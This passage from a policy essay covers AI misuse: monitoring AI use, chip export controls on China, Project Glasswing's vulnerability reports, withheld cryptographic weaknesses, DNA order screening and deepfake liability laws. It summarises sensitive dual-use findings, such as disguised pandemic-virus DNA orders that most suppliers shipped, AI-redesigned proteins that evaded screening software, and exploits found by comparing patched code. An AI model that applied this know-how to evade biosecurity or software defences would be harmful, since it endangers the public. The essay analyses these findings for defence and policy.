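Monitoring how AI is used intrudes on privacy much more than monitoring training, because it can mean inspecting millions of people's requests, including medical questions and business secrets, while checking large training runs means questioning a few companies about very large bills. Ansari observes that the law on monitoring use is less developed than the technology. A government could limit the intrusion by requiring routine records only of who runs large amounts of computing, and allowing access to individual requests only with specific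 evidence of misuse.

### Did the controls slow China?

The case that export controls have constrained China starts with its shortage of advanced chips. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, and their share had been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described shortages, according to Feith. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's problem was access to advanced chips, not money. Smuggled chips can also cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which buyers would be unlikely to pay if Huawei sold a good substitute.

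Critics of the controls point out that Chinese companies publish models only a few months behind the best American ones, and that DeepSeek became famous for getting so much from limited hardware. Restrictions also guarantee customers for Huawei. Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang argues that keeping Nvidia out of China endangers the spread of American technology. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that China can't make enough chips to compete with Nvidia and that, while chips are scarce, every chip sold to China is one an American company can't have.

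The evidence that export controls reduced China's computing power is stronger than the evidence that they caused its progress. China was spending heavily on domestic chips well before October 2022, and every AI company has reason to economise, since computing is its largest expense. Scarcity probably made Chinese engineers work harder on efficiency, but DeepSeek would presumably have used the same techniques on more chips if it could have bought them. China's decision in 2025 to restrict imports of the H20 also suggests Beijing wants independence from Nvidia even when Washington permits sales.

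Chinese companies are further behind in computing than in what their models can do. A company with limited chips can concentrate them on one important training run and run fewer experiments or serve fewer customers. It can also learn from published research and, if Anthropic's accusations are right, from the answers of a competitor's models. The controls therefore look more useful for limiting how widely China can use advanced AI than for preventing it from gaining a particular capability.

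### Which countries gain from leniency

Countries that host data centres gain construction work, electricity sales and tax revenue, while the United States bears much of the security risk it wants to prevent. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* identified India, Brazil, the Middle East and Johor in Malaysia as places whose plans for very large data centres the Diffusion Rule might disrupt. Governments in these places have little reason of their own to turn away paying Chinese customers.

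These countries are in a weaker position than the havens for offshore gambling because they need a steady supply of American-designed chips. Washington can punish leniency by withholding the next shipment. But it also exempts American-owned data centres from the new licences for the five countries, so a Malaysian company may see the policy as a way to hand its business to Microsoft or Amazon. If Huawei eventually has spare chips to export, host countries will be able to refuse American conditions more easily.

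China can also retaliate. In September 2025 the United States extended its trade blacklists to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. China then tightened its controls on rare earths. After the two governments reached a truce, the Commerce Department suspended the ownership rule until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register.

Shared rules among the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands can keep another supplier from replacing Nvidia. American rules already cover many foreign-made chips because their makers use American technology, but cooperation is especially important for the Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines that Chinese chipmakers can't yet replace. Shared rules would not stop Chinese customers from renting computing abroad, since a data centre in Malaysia or Brazil can serve them even if the host country neither makes nor exports chips.

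Heim and colleagues think that cloud oversight needs wide international adoption, or customers will move to places with weaker checks. The chip-making states could offer reliable supplies to any country that requires data centres to identify their large customers and lets inspectors count the chips. Host governments would then risk losing those supplies if they were lenient, and a Chinese company would gain less by moving from Malaysia to Brazil if every country were offered the same terms.

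## Fixing software and screening DNA orders before capabilities spread

Export controls and providers' refusals can delay the spread of a dangerous capability, but the open-weight releases of 2026 suggest that the delay may last only months. The delay is still useful if the people at risk use it to protect themselves.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period, which is roughly the same as the diffusion lag, an "adaptation buffer". During it, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

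Toner thinks permanent control is unrealistic because a given capability gets cheaper to reproduce every year. To keep one capability away from terrorists forever, a government would have to watch more and more people. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year, until inspectors had to check anyone with a large enough plot of land.

Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release for a while, or by forecasting a capability earlier so that preparation starts sooner. Toner doesn't promise that either will be enough. Someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or the companies that run power grids could be very slow to change.

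*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as anything that reduces the harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. It distinguishes between avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying them. If a ransomware gang might attack a hospital, for example, police can avoid the harm by arresting the gang before it strikes, and the hospital can defend itself by fixing the flaw the gang would try to exploit. If the attack succeeds anyway, good backups remedy some of the damage.

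### Early access for defenders

Project Glasswing is the clearest attempt so far to use an adaptation buffer. Anthropic launched it on 7 April with partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). The partners could use Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws while Anthropic kept the model from the public.

Some partners found many flaws in their software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and considered 400 of them serious.

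On 2 June, Anthropic announced new members of Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. For that skill, the buffer lasted about four months from the April launch.

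### Thousands of reports, hundreds of fixes

Outsiders can best follow what happened with open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the flaws that its models find there. These were the figures on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude identified | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
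| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

About one in eight reported findings had a fix. The share may be higher among real flaws, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check, and some of those will be false alarms.

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck gives a lower count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026): 217 fixes, only 15 of them since September. He took the number from Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, which shows fewer fixes than the dashboard, possibly because it reveals a flaw's details only after a waiting period. Garrity also compares the fixes with all 37,966 possible flaws, most of which nobody had yet reported to a maintainer. KIberblick's *Glasswing*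 (2026), an article on a German AI site, adds that the public figures leave out fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly make to their own products.

Garrity's criticism of the quality of the reports is stronger. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares Claude's and maintainers' ratings of the same findings. Claude considered 91.5% of them serious, and the maintainers 51.3%. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had looked into, 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Curl is only one project out of 680, but each false alarm takes up a volunteer's time.

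Anthropic says that there are too few people to check and fix flaws, and that some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly. In August it announced a $35 million fund for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). In October it launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. This gets the findings to them sooner, but it also adds work for people who were already short of time.

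Companies that pay staff to fix their own code do much better. Anthropic reported in May that business customers had used a publicly available Claude model to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Early access therefore helps most where the organisation that gets the model also controls the software. A volunteer project that millions of products depend on may need money and programmers more than another list of bugs.

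### Can fixes arrive within four months?

A fix doesn't protect users until they install it. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. The maintainers fixed the library, but manufacturers then had to build the new version into their products and get it onto devices people already owned.

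Maintainers took an average of two weeks to fix a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found, but organisations take longer to install fixes. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives a median of 43 days for organisations to fully fix flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, up from 32 the year before. Organisations had completely fixed only 26% of these flaws, so the median presumably leaves out the ones they never finished. Poireault's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (2026) reports a median of 87 days from a different dataset. Organisations probably take even longer to fix flaws that nobody is exploiting yet.

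If writing a fix takes two weeks and installing it takes 43–87 days, a typical user has the fix roughly 57–101 days after the maintainer hears about the flaw. If an open-weight model could build similar exploits about 120 days after Mythos Preview appeared, the maintainer needed to hear within the first three to nine weeks for the fix to arrive in time. Just over six weeks after the launch, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws in open-source software, and maintainers had fixed 75. More than 30,000 possible flaws were still unreported in November, well after GLM-5.3 came out.

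So the buffer was long enough for a company like Mozilla, which can find a flaw, fix it and send the update directly to its users, but too short for much of the software whose fixes pass through volunteers, manufacturers and busy IT departments. The diffusion lag would have to be several months longer, or each of these steps much faster, for most of those fixes to reach users in time.

Publishing a fix also creates a danger, because an attacker can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to do this with Firefox. Pogorelec (2026) reports figures from the security company Rapid7 showing that 71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure. If AI finds flaws faster but users don't install fixes any faster, users could be more exposed for a while than before.

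In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of the best uses of that window are precautions that help even against undiscovered flaws, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, switching off unneeded features and keeping records that reveal an intruder.

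### A weakness that two laboratories found separately

Much of the encryption that protects the internet relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. If someone finds a fast solution, people may have to replace the encryption method on both ends of every connection, because a small software fix may not be enough.

Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses of this kind while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government first and were withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their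 own switch to those standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as confirming that the discovery was new, valid and concerned algorithms in use. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. He said post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic.

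Anthropic had been more open about earlier findings. In July it published attacks on a proposed signature method and on a weakened version of AES, a standard cipher (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). Neither affected any system in use, so there was little reason to keep them secret. The December weaknesses do concern systems in use. Publishing the methods would help attackers immediately, while replacing the encryption takes years.

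Secrecy also has drawbacks. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes rumours that whole families of encryption had collapsed and that banks would be vulnerable within days. Organisations also have to decide how urgently to spend money without knowing which algorithms are affected or how badly. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies supported the US government's call for everyone to switch sooner, which is useful advice even without those details.

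The secret probably won't last, because two companies found such weaknesses separately within months. Other researchers also learn from the announcement that there is something to find. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five other laboratories could make the discovery and each has a 1% chance of doing so in any month, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 30% by the end of June 2027 and about 91% by the end of 2030. If the monthly chance is 5%, the chance by the end of June 2027 rises to 83%.

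If someone else makes the same discovery, an attack need not follow, since they might also keep quiet. But the next finder might equally be an intelligence service that keeps the discovery secret in order to use it. Rediscovery will become more likely as models improve, and once an open-weight model can do the same research, no company will be able to keep others from repeating it.

The early date Anthropic and OpenAI set for themselves therefore looks sensible. Britain has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, which leaves much longer for someone else to find the weaknesses. Switching also can't protect messages that someone has already recorded in the hope of decrypting them later.

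Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people attack widely used cryptography. They oppose limits on legitimate research, arguing that "American labs are not the only research labs". That argument applies equally to the safeguards, which can't restrict other developers' models.

### How a company screens a DNA order

Defenders can also prepare for biological threats. An AI model might help a novice understand how to make a dangerous virus, but the novice would still need biological material. Toner lists tighter screening of DNA orders among the ways to use the buffer. Screening works whichever model the novice used, including an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

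Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from commercial suppliers for work on medicines, crops and vaccines. The customer sends a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T, and the supplier builds the molecule and posts it. A careful supplier makes two checks first.

In the first check, software compares the ordered DNA sequence with databases of genes from dangerous viruses and bacteria and genes for toxins. If it finds a worrying match, a trained employee looks at what the gene does, since many genes in a dangerous organism are harmless on their own and also occur in harmless relatives.

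The other is a know-your-customer check, in which the supplier finds out whether the buyer's institution exists and whether the order makes sense for its work. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order a gene that nobody else should have. If the answers are unconvincing, the supplier can refuse the order and tell the authorities.

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to make both checks, has long estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The share of dangerous orders that gets screened could be far lower, because a person who wants to avoid screening has every reason to use a supplier outside the group.

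### What tests of screening have found

In 2023, researchers from Kevin Esvelt's laboratory at MIT tested DNA order screening with the FBI's knowledge. They placed disguised orders for pieces of DNA from a historical pandemic virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The pieces were not a working virus, and turning them into one would have taken considerable skill. But the result suggests that a supplier's promise to screen orders is weak evidence that it would catch someone trying to deceive it.

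A team led by Microsoft researchers tested the screening software in work published in *Science* in October 2025. They used AI tools to redesign proteins of concern on a computer, without making any of them, and found that the software missed many of the new designs. The developers then updated their programs, which afterwards caught on average about 97% of the designs the researchers considered most likely to work.

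The team told governments and suppliers before publishing, and gave the sensitive details to an organisation that decides who may see them. This resembles the handling of the cryptographic weaknesses, but the fix was much faster because a few developers could update the software that many suppliers use. Replacing encryption takes work by almost everybody who relies on it.

### Rules with the familiar gaps

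American rules have relied mainly on conditions attached to federal funding. Under President Biden's 2023 order on AI, the White House drew up a framework that required federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from suppliers that declared they screened orders. It did not apply to companies using their own money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement with better ways of verifying compliance within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. By early 2026 Congress had not passed a general screening requirement.

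Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024 that asks suppliers to screen orders and customers. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening a legal duty across the EU. Export-control laws in many countries already require licences to ship some genetic material from listed pathogens abroad, but they don't replace screening every domestic order.

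Requiring suppliers to screen orders would also help those that already do it well. Checks cost money and delay orders, so a company that skips them can charge less and deliver faster. If every supplier in a large market had to screen, careful suppliers would no longer lose business to domestic competitors that skip the checks.

Foreign sellers would remain a problem. A country can require screening from anyone who ships DNA to its customers, but a seller abroad may ignore the rule, and customs officers can't tell what a tube contains by looking at it. The American government could offer foreign suppliers benefits, such as the right to sell to federally funded laboratories, if they screen their orders. That would give it influence over companies that need the American market, much as access to Nvidia chips gives it influence over foreign data centres.

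Benchtop synthesisers also weaken the chokepoint, because they let a laboratory make its own DNA without ordering from a supplier. The American framework and the British guidance both ask manufacturers to check buyers, and a manufacturer can also build screening into the machine. Few companies make these machines now, so regulators have a chance to set the rules early. As the machines get cheaper and better, laboratories will make more DNA themselves, and preventing misuse will depend more on the manufacturer's software and the owner's honesty.

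Suppliers also know little about which orders their competitors have refused, so a customer turned away by a careful supplier can try another. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 proposed a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. This would make it harder for refused customers to buy elsewhere, although suppliers would have to protect customers' trade secrets and give people a way to correct a mistaken suspicion.

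### One gap against many defences

Critics of this approach point out that defenders have to close every gap because an attacker needs only one. Figures on software support this, as attackers often strike within a week of learning about a flaw, while organisations leave most known flaws partly unfixed for much longer. Similarly, one careless DNA supplier might be enough for a buyer whom all the others had refused.

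Defenders have an advantage because attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws, so an organisation can fix the likely targets first. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) found this pattern at Microsoft. Of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, it knew of only two that attackers had exploited. This advantage may shrink if AI makes it easier to write exploits for flaws that attackers used to ignore.

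An intruder also has to succeed at several steps. Stealing a company's data might take five, such as entering the network, obtaining a password and copying files without setting off an alarm. If the intruder has an 80% chance of getting through each step, the chance of completing all five is about 33% (0.8^5). If better defences reduce each chance to 50%, it falls to about 3%, so defences can make theft much less likely without being perfect. But the steps are not fully independent, and a skilled intruder can try again after a failure.

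Defenders can also use AI to find mistakes in software before they release it, when attackers have had no chance to exploit them. Anthropic hopes this will eventually give defenders a permanent advantage. That is plausible for companies that check all their new code and can update their old products, but much less likely for a hospital that depends on equipment its manufacturer no longer supports.

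The value of partial protection depends on the harm. Hospitals are far better off if better software prevents nine out of ten ransomware attacks, but if DNA screening stops nine out of ten attempts to start a pandemic, the tenth could still kill millions of people. Screening is worth having because it makes such an attempt harder and the police more likely to notice it, but governments can't rely on it alone. Toner's list therefore also includes disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment, and vaccines that manufacturers can produce quickly, all of which would also help against a natural outbreak.

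## Laws aimed at those who make and sell sexual deepfakes

No equivalent of a vaccine or software fix can protect a photograph from an app that undresses the person in it. Governments can't withdraw the image models behind such apps either, because people have already downloaded too many copies. Lawmakers in the United States, Britain and the European Union have therefore targeted the people who create, publish or sell sexual deepfakes. This should be the best case for replacing control over tools with liability for conduct, because victims often find out what happened and the picture itself is evidence.

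### Who is liable for what

| Law | Who is liable | For what | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, criminal part | Anyone who publishes an image | Knowingly publishing a sexual image of an identifiable person without consent, whether real or made with AI | In force since May 2025 |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal part | Websites and apps that carry users' posts | Failing to remove an image and its duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request | In force since 19 May 2026 |
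| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Anyone who makes an image | Creating a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to | In force since February 2026 |
| UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Makers and sellers of nudification tools; platforms | Making or supplying a tool; failing to remove an image within 48 hours | Law since 29 April 2026, with some parts starting later |
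| EU AI Act, as amended in July 2026 | Suppliers of AI systems, and those who use them for this purpose | Supplying a system meant for such images or lacking adequate safeguards; using one to make them | Ban applies since 2 December 2026 |

Under the American act, publishing a deepfake of an adult carries up to two years in prison, and prosecutors must show that the publisher intended or caused harm. For images of minors, the maximum is three years. The act does not punish someone who makes a deepfake and keeps it private, or a company that only sells the tool for making one.

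Britain goes further. The UK government's summary of the 2026 act lists making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a nudification tool as crimes. Platforms must also prevent re-uploads of removed images, and technology executives face new liability risks, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026).

It is unclear whether prosecutors can use the tool offence yet. In *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders*, Tang (2026) expected the act to take effect on 29 June, but DWF's guide for police forces, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, lists parts that still need a start date. A guide by the law firm Lawtons describes the tool offence as "to be included" in the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which suggests the offence was not yet in force when the guide appeared.

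### Europe treats a nudifier as an unsafe product

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the two tests for suppliers in the amended AI Act. A supplier breaks the ban if its system is intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent. It also breaks the ban if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without significant technical modification and lacks reasonable safeguards. The second test can apply to a general chatbot such as Grok.

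The ban would still not cover many of the pictures that caused the Grok scandal. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) excludes partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. An app that edits a photo to put a colleague in a bikini may therefore be lawful under the AI Act, although it could break other laws.

Under the preamble, when users get around a supplier's safeguards, the corrections the supplier must make depend partly on how it released the system, including whether it was open source. A company that publishes an image model with good safeguards would therefore probably not be liable if a stranger retrains it to make pornography of an actress, but a business that offered the retrained model to Europeans as an undressing service would be liable.

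Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But for small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two, so a nudify company with a turnover of €1 million would risk a fine of at most €70,000. Losing access to the European market would probably hurt it more than the fine.

The ban is too new to have an enforcement record, and in June many countries couldn't have enforced it. Soares (2026), in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*, reported that only eight member states had designated an authority to enforce it, and that even those authorities had limited powers until their parliaments passed national laws. Italy and Denmark were among the few countries that had passed them.

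The AI Act also generally exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so national criminal law will probably have to deal with a teenager who uses AI to turn a classmate's photo into a fake nude. A separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise publishing sexual deepfakes that are likely to cause serious harm.

Minnesota's attempt to ban nudification technology shows why such a ban is harder in the United States. xAI, Grok's developer, sued in July 2026, arguing that the law was unconstitutional. A federal judge declined to block the law in September, but an appeals court paused it during xAI's appeal, according to IBTimes UK's *Minnesota's Ban on AI-Generated Fake Nudes Put on Hold* (2026). On the blog Techdirt, Mike Masnick objects that the law's definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh and that the law applies even if the person pictured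 consented. The European ban avoids both problems. A similarly narrow American law would have a better chance in court, though it would still face a First Amendment challenge.

### Ordinary users leave evidence

The US Department of Justice believes that James Strahler, of Ohio, was the first person convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. He pleaded guilty in April 2026, almost 11 months after the Act became law. He had installed more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone. He harassed his victims with calls, voicemails, text messages and online posts.

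Taking away any one of those models would have made little difference to Strahler, because he had so many others, but arresting him stopped him from using all of them. 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reported that his devices held over 3,000 abuse images, some real and some made with AI. He received a 15-year prison sentence, but he had also admitted cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, and those crimes probably account for most of it.

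Many other offenders are schoolboys whose classmates know who made the pictures, but proving it can still be difficult. A New Jersey girl says boys at her school used the nudify app ClothOff on photos of her and other girls three years before her family sued, according to New Jersey 101.5. Local authorities declined to prosecute, citing the difficulty of getting evidence from the suspects' devices. In another lawsuit, described in Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students*, parents and their daughters allege that boys at a private school made hundreds of explicit images of at least 59 girls. The families sued the school and AI companies but named only the school.

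Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. A 14-year-old who thinks of a deepfake as a joke has probably never heard of Strahler, but he may well notice if his school reports every case to the police. So the laws should deter identifiable users best where victims come forward and police have time to search a phone. Nobody seems to have measured whether the laws have reduced the number of deepfakes.

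### Sellers need customers

A company that sells a service for digitally undressing people in photos has to advertise and take payments, which gives prosecutors and victims a way to find it. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify websites, which had drawn more than 200 million visits in six months. By June 2025, ten of the sites were offline or no longer available in California, and one operator, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 and accept a permanent ban on running such websites.

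That payment was small for the industry. In July 2025 Indicator, a publication about online deception, estimated that 85 nudify websites were making a combined total of up to $36 million a year. That averages up to about $424,000 a site, so $100,000 would be roughly three months' revenue. Briver's ban matters more if its customers don't move to other sites.

Meta sued Joy Timeline HK, the company behind the nudify app CrushAI, in Hong Kong in June 2025 to stop it from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. The researcher Alexios Mantzarlis had counted more than 8,000 CrushAI advertisements on Meta's platforms in the first two weeks of that year, and estimated that about 90% of the traffic to CrushAI's websites came from those platforms. Meta was therefore the chokepoint, and it sued partly because its own advertising checks had failed. Winning would make it harder for CrushAI to find customers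 but would not outlaw the app. The Hong Kong court at least had power over the company. No judgment appears to have been published.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can use the TAKE IT DOWN Act against sellers of nudify tools only indirectly, because the act does not ban the tools. The FTC says it sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer them, saying the companies appeared to give victims no way to request the removal of images from their platforms. Each violation can cost $53,088, so a company that ignored 100 valid requests could owe about $5.3 million. But a seller could comply by adding a removal form and answering requests promptly, and still sell the tool.

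Commercial sellers are probably the easiest of the three groups to deter, if governments use the laws they have passed. They want to make money, and a lawsuit or a lost advertising account reduces their profits. The British tool offence would add the risk of a criminal conviction. These pressures also depend on other companies, since a seller who loses a lawsuit can ignore the judgment unless a bank, an advertising platform or a web host acts on it.

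### Two years of looking for ClothOff

ClothOff shows how much harder it is to deter operators who hide abroad. Both main app stores removed the app and most social networks banned it, but people could still use it on the web and through Telegram, according to TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight*. The company behind it is registered in the British Virgin Islands, and lawyers for the New Jersey girl believe a brother and sister in Belarus run it.

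In October 2025 a clinic at Yale Law School and the trial lawyer Shane Vogt sued on the girl's behalf, asking a court to make ClothOff delete all its images and shut down. The defendants were hard to find. According to Indicator, ClothOff told Fox News that its service could not create child abuse images and that it blocks attempts to depict people who have not consented. The complaint alleges that several other nudifiers send their pictures through ClothOff's system. If so, closing ClothOff would also disable them, at least until they found another supplier or ran an open-weight model themselves.

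In the same month as the lawsuit, Italy's privacy regulator ordered ClothOff to stop processing Italians' data. Like the regulator's order against DeepSeek, this one had little force against an operator that had no need to deal with Italy. An American court could enter a default judgment if the defendants never appeared, but it could not make Belarus hand them over.

US courts can still order the seizure of a .com domain name wherever the website's operator lives, because the company that manages all .com addresses is in Virginia. The US Department of Justice's *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026) announced in October that an international operation had seized two websites used to share child abuse material and nonconsensual images. Another of the department's announcements describes the seizure of domain names for websites that published nude forgeries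 of famous women, after a judge found probable cause to believe that people were using the domains to violate the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

These seizures also rely on a chokepoint, and they have the same weakness as the action against Kiwi Farms, because an operator who is still free can register another domain name. They do interrupt the business and drive away some casual visitors. Arresting the operator would do more, but that requires knowing who the operator is and having a government willing to cooperate. Without both, the new laws are unlikely to deter operators.

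### Removing an image within 48 hours

Victims who cannot find the person responsible can still ask a website to take the image down. The FTC (2026) began enforcing the 48-hour rule on 19 May and opened a website for complaints about platforms that fail to act. The agency does not appear to have published the number of removal requests, refusals or mistaken removals, so outsiders cannot tell how well the rule works.

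Free-speech groups such as EFF think the rule will make platforms delete lawful material. Platforms have only two days to establish who appears in a picture and whether they consented. A platform risks a fine if it ignores a valid request, but the act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful image in good faith. The act has no specific penalty for false requests and does not require platforms to let the uploader contest a removal. American copyright law has both safeguards, yet people still use it to remove criticism. In a speech to Congress in March 2025, President Trump said he would use the new law himself, because nobody was treated worse online than he was.

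The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which works with victims and campaigned for years to criminalise nonconsensual images, shares this objection. It supported punishing those who publish the images but opposed the removal rule as too easy to misuse.

Supporters answer that an image can reach a victim's whole school in an afternoon, long before any court could act. Senator Ted Cruz, a sponsor of the act, often described how deepfakes of a 14-year-old Texan stayed on Snapchat for almost nine months, until his office intervened. Supporters also note that the rule covers only intimate images of identifiable people. A request must include a signature, enough information to find the image and a statement that the person did not consent.

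The argument for speed is convincing, but it isn't a reason for the act to lack protection against false requests. Congress could penalise people who knowingly file them and let uploaders appeal after the image comes down. Victims would get help just as quickly, and a journalist whose lawful picture was removed could appeal to have it restored.

### When punishment comes too late

Liability is well suited to sexual deepfakes because the harm, though often severe, comes from many separate acts against particular people. A victim can complain, investigators can trace the picture, and a conviction may deter others. A law that prevented half of these acts would still prevent a lot of suffering, and legislators could improve it by learning from the cases it missed.

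None of this would work well against a person who uses an open-weight model to help start a pandemic. A court could not compensate the dead, and no individual has enough money to pay for millions of deaths. A person who can't pay for all the harm they might cause has too little financial reason to avoid it, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. The threat of prison doesn't deter an attacker who expects to die or doesn't care about being caught. Legislators also can't wait for the first attack to learn what their law failed to prevent.

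A defender of criminal law can reply that it lets police act before an attack. American law makes it a crime to possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, or to attempt or conspire to get one, with a maximum sentence of life. Preparing for terrorism carries the same maximum sentence in Britain. Fear of informants also makes it harder to recruit help.

Sometimes this works. In June 2018 German police arrested a man in Cologne who had made ricin, a poison, from castor beans. He had bought more than 3,000 beans online, and foreign intelligence services had noticed. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison. But the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, killing eight people, and was still free to attack the Tokyo subway nine months later.

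Police need a lead, such as an unusual purchase, a message or a nervous accomplice. An attacker who gets technical advice from a model on a private computer may need fewer accomplices, but a DNA supplier that checks its customers can still give police a lead. Surveillance can produce more leads, but watching everyone who downloads a capable model would intrude on a vast number of innocent people to find very few murderers.
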